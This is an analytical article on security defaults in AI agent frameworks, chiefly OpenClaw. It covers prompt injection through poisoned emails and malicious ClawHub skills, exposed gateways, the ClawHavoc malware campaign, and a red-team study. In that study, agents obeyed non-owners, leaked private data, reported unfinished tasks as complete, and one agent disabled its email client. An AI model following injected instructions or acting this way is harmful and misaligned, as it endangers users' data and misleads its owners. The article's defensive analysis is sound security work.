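# Security defaults and limits on use in fast-spreading AI agent frameworks

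## What agent frameworks are, and why their security tends to come late

An AI agent framework is software that connects a large language model to tools such as a command shell, a file system, a web browser and messaging accounts, and runs the model in a loop until a task is complete. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent framework can run the model's text as a command on the user's computer. The programming tools Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, work this way. So does OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's free, open-source assistant, which Goldman profiled in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026). It can read a person's messages, send email and make restaurant reservations. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw collected more than 330,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub within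 months of its release in November 2025.

A program with this much reach needs rules about who may give it instructions and what it may access. In several fast-growing frameworks, those rules matured only after people were already using the software, as happened earlier with the video service Zoom, the database MongoDB and Microsoft Windows. Some companies and governments responded by banning the software, and some makers changed its default settings. How much either response can achieve depends on how an agent runs.

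### One request through the loop

Suppose a user sends OpenClaw a Telegram message asking it to find the plumber's latest invoice in her email and forward it to her accountant. The message goes to the gateway, OpenClaw's central server process, which authenticates connections and carries messages between chat apps, the model and tools. The gateway checks whether she is allowed to give the agent tasks. If she is, the runtime, which carries out the task, assembles a prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the prompt combines the project's base instructions, startup files and text from installed skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task.

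The model takes all this in as text and returns text, but runs nothing itself. Its output may be an answer or a structured request to use a tool, such as a search of the mailbox for "plumber" within a range of dates. The runtime checks that the request has the right form, performs the search, and adds the emails it finds to the text for the model's next turn. On that turn the model outputs a request to send one of the emails to the accountant, and the runtime sends it. The loop ends when the model returns a reply with no tool request. A loop can run for a long time. OpenClaw's default time limit for a single model attempt is 48 hours.

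### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the emails in the search results comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to upload the user's saved passwords to a web address. The email enters the model's input alongside the user's request, and the model may follow the attacker's instruction.

This is prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both come from mixing trusted and untrusted material in one channel. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the operator's instructions and the stranger's email end up in a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction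 by where it came from. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker forbids. Jailbreaking mostly harms the maker's reputation, whereas prompt injection harms the user.

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in content that an attacker could have written;
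- it can send information out, whether by email, by a web request or merely by loading an image from an address that the attacker controls.

He lists fourteen products in which he had seen the attack between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A vendor can do this only when it controls the whole product, so it cannot protect a user who combines a mail tool from one source with a browser tool from another, as agent frameworks are designed to let users do.

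An attacker needs all three conditions to steal data but fewer to destroy it. An agent that reads email from strangers and can delete files can do harm without sending anything out.

Filters help somewhat. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes how the framework wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted, and strips out strings that some models would take for control codes. But the labels are more text for the model to interpret, and Willison's objection to commercial filters, that stopping 95 percent of attacks is a failing grade in web security, applies to any partial defence. An attacker who sends a hundred differently worded emails should expect about five to get through such a filter. OpenClaw's own guidance tells operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit what a manipulated model could do.

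Willison's conditions are hard to limit because each is also a feature. The agent needs access to the mailbox to find the invoice and a way to send data out to get it to the accountant. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Goldman that this is the basic tension in such systems, because more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

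### Where a default decides the outcome

A few settings determine whether the attacker's sentence does any damage, and many users leave them at their defaults.

On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw's gateway now listens by default only on loopback, a network address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. OpenClaw's *Security* lists exceptions, including the ready-made container images, which accept connections more widely. These defaults keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but they don't stop the poisoned email, which comes in through a tool the user connected herself.

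The first real obstacle to the upload command is an approval prompt, if there is one. The prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it, and a user who sees that her passwords would be sent to an unfamiliar address will probably refuse. For a single trusted operator, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host computer without asking. Its *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate user experience choice. The choice is defensible, because people who face many prompts start approving them without reading them.

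A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, whether or not anyone is paying attention. The upload command could run inside one and have no passwords to upload. OpenClaw's sandbox is an opt-in control, meaning that it works only if the user turns it on. When it is off, tools run directly on the host, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

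Extensions open another route that doesn't require email. The runtime puts a skill's text into the prompt next to the project's own instructions, and Wang and colleagues point out that a skill can also carry executable scripts. A framework's default choice of trusted publishers therefore determines who can write part of the agent's instructions.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for computer security. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless an explicit condition permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares it to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. The rule makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and the designer fixes it. But if the system allows everything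 except what is on a list of prohibitions, and the designer forgets one, it still works for legitimate users, so the gap that lets intruders in can go unnoticed for years.

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, argues that the rule may no longer be enough for cars and aircraft, where refusing a command can itself be dangerous. An office assistant is closer to the systems of 1975, because refusing a command usually causes only a delay. A more awkward problem for agents is another principle on Saltzer and Schroeder's list, that protection should be easy enough for people to apply routinely. Users will soon switch off a default that blocks the task they installed the software for.

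How much these defaults matter depends on how many people change them, and the best-known evidence on that comes from outside computing. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied an American company that began enrolling new staff in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Participation rose sharply, and many of the new staff kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset investment fund, a combination few employees had picked when they had to choose for themselves. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42 percent agreed when the default was not to donate, 82 percent when the default was to donate, and 79 percent when there was no default.

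Evidence from pensions and organ donation may not apply to software, since people who install an agent from a command line may be more willing to change a setting than a new employee filling in a pension form. If people do tend to keep software defaults, a safe default protects those who never open the settings page, because it denies access or isolates the program until the user deliberately allows more. Correcting a bad default late helps less, because copies already running keep their old settings until someone updates or reconfigures them.

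### Why shipping first pays

Products kept shipping with permissive settings even though the principle was old and the stakes were clear. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad engineering.

Network effects make a piece of software more valuable to each user as more people use it, partly because other developers write add-ons for whatever is popular. Switching later is expensive. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant product, so releasing a few months earlier can be worth more to a company than any improvement it could make in that time. Anderson calls the resulting attitude the "Microsoft philosophy" of shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3, and he describes it as perfectly rational.

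Winning the race also depends on attracting developers to build on the platform, often even more than on attracting users, and mandatory security makes those developers' work harder. Anderson's example is Windows NT, which had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls irrelevant. In an agent framework, these developers are the people who write skills and tool connectors.

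Buyers cannot see how secure a product is, so they cannot punish vendors for neglecting security. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. A town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars are on offer, and once buyers realize this, the price drops to $1,000. Secure software is like the good car because it costs more to make but looks the same from outside. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) adds that vendors often don't know how secure their products are either.

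Security also depends on who bears the losses when it fails. Anderson found that American banks, which had to prove a customer wrong to refuse a disputed cash-machine withdrawal, suffered much less fraud than British banks, which could leave the customer to prove the bank wrong. The American banks also spent less on security but used the money better, because the losses were theirs. If an attacker steals a user's mailbox through an agent, the theft harms the user and everyone who wrote to her in confidence. Her correspondents didn't choose the software, and its maker owes most of them nothing.

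Anderson's argument can be written as a comparison. Let L be the value of the lead that a maker loses by delaying a release to secure it, H the expected harm from releasing without that work, and s the share of H that the maker bears through lost customers, lawsuits or repairs. The maker gains by shipping first whenever L > sH. Network effects raise L, while s is lower when buyers cannot judge security and when victims are not customers. If s is 5 percent, a lead worth $1 million financially justifies releasing a product expected to do nearly $20 million of damage.

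Anderson and Moore predict from this that platform vendors will commonly ignore security while they build their market position, then add it, even to excess, once they have captured the market, because by then it helps to lock customers in. If they are right, the cases should show permissive defaults in products that are racing for users, and tightening after the race or after something raises s, such as a scandal, a ban, a large customer's refusal or a law. Publicity seems to raise s too. Anderson and Moore cite work by Arora and colleagues showing that public disclosure of vulnerabilities made vendors fix them faster. A product that launched with strict defaults in a contested market and won anyway would count against the theory.

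Agent frameworks remain open to prompt injection partly because nobody has a complete fix. Not knowing how to do better is a much less plausible reason for leaving out passwords, loopback addresses or sandboxes, which are all decades old. Incentives or lack of time look like better explanations for those omissions.

### A free project with one developer

Anderson had companies like Microsoft in mind, and some of the argument applies less well to OpenClaw, which began as one developer's free project. A free project can't charge more for better security, and without licence revenue it has less reason to lock users in later. The project also didn't hide its quality the way a used-car seller does. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a documentation page from that January, when the software was still called Clawdbot, describes it as "both a product and an experiment" and warns that no setup is perfectly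 secure. Such warnings help only readers who can act on them, and Shea-Blymyer doubted that most average users would fully understand the problems involved.

Other parts of the argument apply more strongly to a free, open-source project. An early lead attracts attention and contributors, much as it brings sales to a commercial product. Free software can spread as fast as people hear of it, with no purchasing department to review it, but the time for reading vulnerability reports is still limited to what one person and any volunteers can spare. Open code does let outsiders find and repair flaws, which closed code does not. On balance, I expect such a project to start out at least as lax as a commercial one and to tighten its security when outside pressure or help arrives, largely regardless of its market dominance.

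### Limits on use and safe defaults

A limit on use is a rule about who may run the software, where, or with what data. An outright ban is the strictest, and Shea-Blymyer's advice that average users might want to stay away from OpenClaw for now is about the mildest. An employer or a government can impose a limit in a day without the maker's cooperation. But it works only on people who obey that authority, and they lose the software's benefits along with its risks.

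Safe defaults and other controls change how the software behaves. Usually only the maker can change a default for everyone, and a late change doesn't reach existing installations. But a safe default does reach users whom no employer supervises, and it lets them keep using the tool. Its weakness is that users can turn it off to get something done.

The two can work together. A company might forbid OpenClaw on staff laptops but allow it in a sandbox on a separate machine that holds no customer data. The ban then keeps the agent off the machines where it would do the most harm if hijacked, and the sandbox limits the damage where people do use it.

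## OpenClaw's default settings and its first year

Peter Steinberger published the program that became OpenClaw on 24 November 2025. It was a weekend project called Warelay because it originally relayed WhatsApp messages. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* recounts that Anthropic raised trademark concerns. Steinberger then renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later.

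Much of the early growth came in those few days. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week, and by 2 March the project had 247,000. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August.

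OpenClaw's GitHub star count doesn't measure how many people use it, because people star software they never install and can run OpenClaw without a GitHub account. But the count does track attention, including from security researchers. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) point out in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that these researchers arrived before the project had a mature process for handling their findings.

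### The defaults one by one

On an ordinary install, the gateway listens only on loopback. Users can open it to their local network or to Tailscale, a service that links a person's own devices over a private network.

The gateway also requires a token or a password. According to OpenClaw's documentation of July 2026, it refuses connections if the user has configured neither, and the setup program generates a token even for a gateway on loopback. Until the first release under the OpenClaw name, at the end of January, users could turn authentication off. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, quotes the release note announcing the removal of this option. Cruz also found that the gateway would accept the single letter "a" as a password.

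On most chat channels, an unknown sender gets a pairing code that expires after an hour. The built-in default puts direct messages from all the senders the owner has approved into one shared session, so the agent may draw on one person's conversation while answering another. The command-line setup program writes a stricter setting that keeps each sender's messages separate.

Command approval is off unless the user tells OpenClaw to ask first or to accept only commands on a list.

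The sandbox is also off by default. When a user turns it on, the default settings keep tools inside it from accessing the agent's usual working folder. OpenClaw also blocks their access to system directories and to folders that usually hold login keys and cloud credentials.

The project has therefore been strict about who may talk to the agent but has placed few limits on what the agent may do afterwards. In its October 2026 documentation, OpenClaw calls the defaults "conservative" and tells users who keep them that they are "in good shape". That is fair for the address, the token and the pairing codes, but hard to reconcile with running commands without prompting the user and leaving the sandbox off.

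### One trusted operator

The maintainers defend this arrangement with what they call a personal assistant trust model. Each gateway belongs to one trusted operator, and anyone who authenticates to the gateway gets the operator's powers. Under this model, an approval prompt adds little because the operator could type the same command in a terminal.

People who share an agent share all of its permissions. If everyone in a company's Slack can message an agent that has access to the finance director's mailbox, they can all in effect use that mailbox. According to OpenClaw's documentation, such groups should run separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines.

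The maintainers also use the trust model to decide which bug reports are valid. They normally close a report that shows only prompt injection, with no bypass of authentication, a policy or the sandbox. They also close reports that assume hostile users on one shared gateway.

The weakness in this reasoning, as OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges, is that an agent with one operator still reads text written by many people. The user looking for her plumber's invoice is the only operator, but with no approval prompts and no sandbox, her passwords are safe only if the model does not follow the instructions in the attacker's email. The maintainers seem aware of this, since they advise running agents with tools only on the newest and strongest models because smaller ones are easier to hijack.

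OpenClaw's developers also publish a stricter setup for users to copy. It denies shell commands, file access and automation, and leaves the agent with little beyond messaging. It is presumably not the default because few people would have installed OpenClaw with so few capabilities.

### Which address the gateway listened on

On 9 February 2026 the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard published a report on exposed OpenClaw instances, which are running copies that answer connections from the public internet, whether or not they require a password. The company blamed OpenClaw's default settings, which its researchers said made the software listen on all network interfaces, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Techzine gives the default address as 0.0.0.0, which means all interfaces.

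Other accounts from the same weeks disagree. On 31 January, Censys, which scans the internet for exposed services, said OpenClaw listened locally by default. Its search at the time matched only instances that still carried one of the older names. Cruz found that the setup program asked users to choose between loopback, the local network and Tailscale.

The most detailed check is an outside review of the code in version 2026.2.6-3, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026). In that version, an ordinary install listened on loopback by default, and the gateway would not start on a wider address without a token or password. The configuration file for Docker, a system for running programs in containers, used a wider address. Some wider setting is hard to avoid there, because a program that listens only on loopback inside a container cannot be reached from outside it.

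SecurityScorecard was therefore right about containers and wrong about ordinary installs, at least for that version. The review sets out to rebut the company's report and several other outside audits, so it is not neutral. It also concedes that copies predating the OpenClaw name, which made up 78 percent of the exposed instances, may have been more permissive. The maintainers did not tighten the startup password check until 26 January.

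A loopback address did not always keep the gateway private, either. Some users put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a web server that takes connections from the internet and passes them to a program on the same machine. These connections appeared to come from the machine itself, and early versions of the gateway trusted local connections automatically. Cruz warns that this could let anyone access an instance without authentication. By 25 January a researcher had found hundreds of exposed control interfaces, according to MITRE (2026), whose ATLAS project catalogues attacks on AI systems.

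The maintainers later changed the rule. According to OpenClaw's May documentation, the gateway does not treat a connection as local if it carries proxy headers and comes from an address the operator has not listed as a trusted proxy. The gateway rejects such connections if authentication is off.

Cruz also explains that people did this because they wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere. They rented a cheap cloud server, chose the local-network option and opened the control page in a browser, but the page would not work over an unencrypted remote connection. Its error message recommended two safer routes and then named a setting that relaxed this check. Switching that setting on was one of the two workarounds Cruz saw most often. The maintainers have since narrowed the setting so that it no longer weakens the check for remote connections. In these cases the default was safe, but users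 bypassed it because it blocked the remote access they wanted.

### Counting exposed instances

Several companies began scanning for OpenClaw in the last week of January. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) covers the first days, when 1,487 machines were announcing the software through a protocol meant for local networks, but only 88 of them had a publicly reachable control panel. SecurityScorecard's count kept rising after its staff wrote their report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the report's figure, while The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives a later count. At the end of March, CyberDesserts (2026) ran a new search of Censys's data for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. In April, AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed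 Online* described a public list that was longer still.

| Date (2026) | Source | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | Modat | Search for control panels on the web | 635 |
| 31 January | Censys | Titles of web pages | 21,639 |
| 27 January–8 February | Cruz | Daily scans of the default port, added together | over 30,000 |
| 9 February | Infosecurity Magazine, on SecurityScorecard | Icons, certificates and domain records | 40,214, on 28,663 addresses |
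| February | The Register, on SecurityScorecard | The same company's running count | over 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Censys's software fingerprint, on four ports | 63,070 |
| April | AI Insight Log | Public list of instances | over 250,000 |

Most of the exposed instances that Censys examined still required a token. The counts don't show whether the owner used the container image, chose the wider address or set up a proxy, so they can't resolve the dispute over defaults. The scans also miss instances that people reach through a private tunnel.

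SecurityScorecard's figures for vulnerable instances are less reliable than its totals. The February coverage reported that 12,812 instances were open to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the machine, and that 63 percent of deployments were exploitable. But 12,812 is 32 percent of the 40,214 instances, or 45 percent of the 28,663 addresses. The company's own blog post, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, puts the vulnerable share at 35.4 percent. That matches a later snapshot on HEAL Security, which lists 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, but this does not show that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

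CyberDesserts reports a fall of about 53 percent, from 135,000 in February to 63,070 in March, and credits the public warnings. Some real fall is plausible, but the two numbers come from different companies' scans, and the March search covered only four ports, whereas Modat had found control panels on a wide range of them. The April list seems to suggest an increase, but it records whether each entry is active, so it may include many copies that have gone offline.

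The scans are more informative about the age of the installations. In SecurityScorecard's data, 78 percent of instances had an older name, and Cruz saw the number of Moltbot instances keep rising after the project was renamed OpenClaw. Copies that old lack the fixes from late January. Attackers were also looking for such machines. On 31 March, according to CyberDesserts, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's default port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious, though some of the probes may have been aimed at other software that uses the same port.

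### A flaw that loopback did not stop

The best-known early vulnerability, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in a public catalogue of software flaws, affected even users who had never exposed their gateway to the internet. OpenClaw's control page runs in the user's browser and stores the token that unlocks the gateway. Before the fix, the page took a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address and sent the token. An attacker who got a user to open a malicious web page could therefore collect the token, connect to the user's real gateway, turn off its safety controls and run commands.

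The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that loopback gave no protection against the flaw because the user's own browser made the outgoing connection. Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the flaw. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.1.29, in late January, and the public announcement followed on 3 February. Security teams aim to release a fix before announcing a flaw, but this fix helped only people who updated.

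The vulnerability was in a trusted web page that had access to both the token and the loopback address but did not check where it was sending the token. The token and the loopback address themselves worked as intended.

### The study of 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University found the same kind of gap in many parts of the code. They collected 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026, each describing one vulnerability in OpenClaw. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 arrived by the end of that month, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and the remaining 247 came in March and April. The researchers sorted the advisories by faulty component, mapped each component to the stages of an attack it could play a part in, and read some of the code changes that fixed the vulnerabilities.

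| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter for shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool handling, including files and browser | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that reaches the model | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

Their main conclusion is that OpenClaw had no common rule for enforcing trust. Each component had its own checks, written for its own circumstances.

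OpenClaw's strictest default is keeping strangers out, which depended on checking each sender against the owner's list of approved people. OpenClaw supported 15 messaging platforms, each with separate code for this check. Thirteen advisories describe code that accepted a display name or username, which people can change, instead of requiring the permanent account number. An owner who had approved "alice" might let in anyone who took that name. The Telegram code did this deliberately for convenience, and one of the project's own tests confirmed that it worked. The fix reversed that test, which now confirms that the message is blocked. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function would have prevented all thirteen flaws.

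The filter for shell commands compared the text of a command with a list of approved ones. A shell interprets that text before running it, so the command that runs can differ from the text the filter checked. Over three days in February, the maintainers fixed three such mismatches as separate bugs. OpenClaw also passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking whether they would undo the isolation, until a fix added 691 lines of code. Before that fix, users who opted in to the sandbox were relying largely on Docker's own defaults.

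Two parts of the code had a flaw similar to the one in the control page. They connected to a gateway address without checking it, which could expose the token. Another flaw let anyone with the token rewrite the list of approved commands. The advisories rated these flaws moderate or high, not critical, but together they made it possible to go from one tool request by the model to control of the user's computer.

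The study's advisory counts depend on where researchers choose to look. The command filter's share of advisories fell from 24 percent in February to 16 percent in April as people examined other parts. Most of the detailed analysis rests on the 190 advisories in the February snapshot, so the study's diagnosis is best supported for the early code. The low count for text that reaches the model does not mean that prompt injection is rare, because the maintainers' rules exclude reports that show only prompt injection.

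### Steinberger's figures

Steinberger answered the critics in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, using figures from 10 January to 30 April. The project received 1,309 reports through GitHub in that period. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Researchers had labelled 109 of the reports critical. The maintainers published 14 of these and closed the other 95 (87 percent).

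Steinberger considers some reports worthless, such as those complaining that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code, or that a setting with "dangerous" in its name is dangerous. Others describe what an attacker could do with a token they already have. He attributes the number of reports to incentives, since a published flaw in a famous project helps a researcher's career. He notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January after too many reports of this kind. He writes that a project can stop everything for an advisory five times a year, but not fifteen times a day. His response was a written trust model that lets maintainers close a bad report by citing a rule.

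His numbers do support one of his claims, that the most alarming reports were the least reliable. The maintainers published 13 percent of the reports labelled critical and 43 percent of the rest. But the project itself wrote the rules for which reports are invalid. It would probably reject a report that a poisoned email can make a default installation run a command, because OpenClaw is behaving as designed. Someone deciding whether to install the software might still want to know about that risk.

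The 535 published advisories are also a large number, averaging almost five a day for nearly four months. Steinberger openly lists authentication bugs, confused privileges and sandbox bypasses among the problems his team fixed. He says some fixes took features away from ordinary users to stop threats from shared use that most of them would never face. He also reports that incoming reports have dropped significantly.

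### *Agents of Chaos* and the disabled guardrails

Steinberger's strongest complaint is about *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and tried to break them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine, with access to email and a Discord chat server.

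The paper describes eleven kinds of failure. Agents followed orders from people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and got stuck in loops that wasted resources. In several cases they reported a task as complete when it was not. One agent was under pressure to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting the message. It disabled its whole email client instead, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge an email.

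Steinberger objects that the researchers ran OpenClaw with administrator rights, broad shell access, disabled guardrails and no sandboxing, but presented the results as what users get by default. He adds that the researchers acknowledged the missing guardrails in a later version of the paper, but that the headlines never reflected this.

The objection applies to only some of these items. Shapira and colleagues list unrestricted shell access, with administrator rights in some cases, among their own project-specific choices. They also put the agents where people other than the owner could give them tasks, and much of what went wrong began with those people. This setup goes against the rule of one trusted operator. Under the documented defaults, an agent ignores a stranger's direct messages until the owner approves the sender.

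The objection is weak on sandboxing, because OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. The experiment's virtual machines kept the agents away from anyone's personal files. An installation on a personal computer can, according to the paper, reach all local files and credentials by default, so the experiment was safer in this respect.

The researchers allowed shell access without approval in February, which may have departed from OpenClaw's default at the time. The code review of the early February version lists human confirmation of commands as the default, but it cites no line of code for this, although it does for most of its other findings. By May, the documentation gave running commands without confirmation as the default and described this as intentional. If the review is right, the project itself dropped the confirmation requirement within three months.

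The paper shows how an agent can behave once several people can instruct it and nothing limits its tools. Steinberger is right that it does not show what happens to a lone user who keeps the defaults. He advises groups to separate agents and credentials and to turn on the sandbox. This is sound advice, but each group has to carry it out for itself.

### Repairs, version 2.0 and NanoClaw

Most of the repairs have strengthened boundaries that already existed. OpenClaw's *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, from May, describes a shared library that stops file-handling code from accessing files outside its folder, and a way to send network traffic through a proxy that can block internal addresses. Where command approval is on, OpenClaw now checks for commands nested inside other commands. The maintainers had also written 148 automated rules to flag past mistakes that recur in new code, each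 based on an earlier advisory, report or review finding. The post also describes remaining gaps. For example, the file library is not a sandbox, and some kinds of network traffic can bypass the proxy.

One fix did come with a way to update old configurations. The Telegram fix would have stopped owners' lists of approved usernames from working, so the maintainers added a command that looks up each username and replaces it with the permanent account number. Owners still have to run the command.

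These improvements came as the project gained help. Steinberger used to make every release alone, and now a second employee of the foundation shares the work. Nvidia contributed engineers' time, Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, and OpenAI provided a tool that searches for flaws. Steinberger says companies running OpenClaw in production are now helping secure it. This fits the idea that a free project becomes more secure when outside pressure and help arrive. The companies' involvement also helps explain why so much of the work addressed threats from shared use, which matter more to companies than to a person with one laptop.

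Version 2.0 began as an attempt to make installation easier. According to OpenClaw's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, it grew to include more than 16,000 code contributions from 933 people. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists simpler setup among the main changes. ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026) mentions better handling of secrets and stronger isolation.

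The sandbox was still off by default. The Register's reviewer criticised this, and also found that OpenClaw stored passwords and keys unencrypted on disk and that its new shared sessions had no file-level or network-level boundary. Container images also still used an exposed address. Easier installation makes these choices matter more because it brings in people who are less likely to know the settings exist.

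NanoClaw, a rival framework, runs its agents in containers as part of its basic design, so users do not have to find and enable a sandbox. VentureBeat judged that it had a smaller attack surface than OpenClaw 2.0 and might suit organisations that want a narrower security boundary. Nvidia's NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a sandbox and limits its network traffic.

This kind of isolation would stop an agent hijacked by the poisoned email from reaching the user's saved passwords, unless she had put them in the container. The agent could still forward her mail to someone else, because it has to read her mailbox to do its job.

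## ClawHub and npm, registries open to any publisher

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill can get users to install hostile instructions themselves, instead of having to hope that an agent opens and follows a poisoned email. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, let almost anyone with a GitHub account publish, and by the start of February 2026 it held hundreds of malicious listings. npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, opened on similar terms in 2010 and has been adding controls since, so its history gives some idea of which controls might work for skills.

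### What a skill contains

A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a few lines of metadata, such as a name and description, and continues in ordinary prose. Any scripts are in the same folder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that an agent reads the metadata first, loads the full instructions when a task seems to match the description, and runs the scripts only when it needs them.

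An npm package is code that a programmer's own software calls, while a skill gives instructions to a model that already has access to the user's mailbox, files and shell. The model works out how to carry out those instructions, so the harmful part of a skill can be plain language. This is a bigger difference from npm than the amount of access a skill gets. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, argues that a malicious skill gets all of the agent's access, while ordinary malware is often limited by a language runtime or a container. That slightly overstates the contrast, because an npm package on a developer's laptop can usually do whatever the developer can.

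Suppose the user who wanted her plumber's invoice installs a skill for handling invoices. The publisher has included an instruction for the agent to copy every invoice to an "archive" address, which belongs to the publisher. The skill contains no code, so an antivirus program has no malicious code to detect. Pairing codes don't help either, because the text arrived with the owner's permission. The agent has no obvious reason to treat this instruction differently from the rest of the skill.

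People also approve a skill only once, usually based on its description. Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does. Their example is a December 2025 demonstration by Cato CTRL, a security research team. The team's skill was supposed to make GIF images but could silently download and run ransomware.

OpenClaw tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. This is good advice, but few people who want a skill to summarize YouTube videos will read its scripts first. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, warned that a bad skill could affect a user's entire system unless the user had turned on a sandbox.

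### The ClawHavoc campaign

The security company Koi published the best-known audit of ClawHub, *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026). Its narrator is Alex, an OpenClaw agent that belongs to the researcher Oren Yomtov. Yomtov and Alex examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, each of which Yomtov checked. News coverage followed on 3 February, including Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (2026).

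Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers picked subjects that people would search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 automatic updaters and 17 skills for Google's office software. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's command-line program, such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped it.

The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section said the skill needed another program to work. On Windows, users had to download a ZIP archive, unlock it with a supplied password and run the program inside. The password kept antivirus scanners from looking into the archive. On a Mac, users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the terminal. The command was partly encoded to hide that it fetched a script from the attackers' server, and that script fetched the malware.

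The Mac malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents, server login keys, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record keystrokes.

The attackers needed only the user or her agent to follow an installation step, and did not rely on a flaw in OpenClaw. An agent allowed to run commands without asking would treat the fake prerequisite like any other instruction and carry it out.

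The remaining six skills worked differently. Two were functional search tools for a prediction market, but an ordinary search also ran a backdoor hidden around line 180 of the code. One appeared to be a weather tool but sent OpenClaw's file of secret keys to an outside address. A reviewer who checked only the installation instructions would have missed these three.

### Why the counts differ

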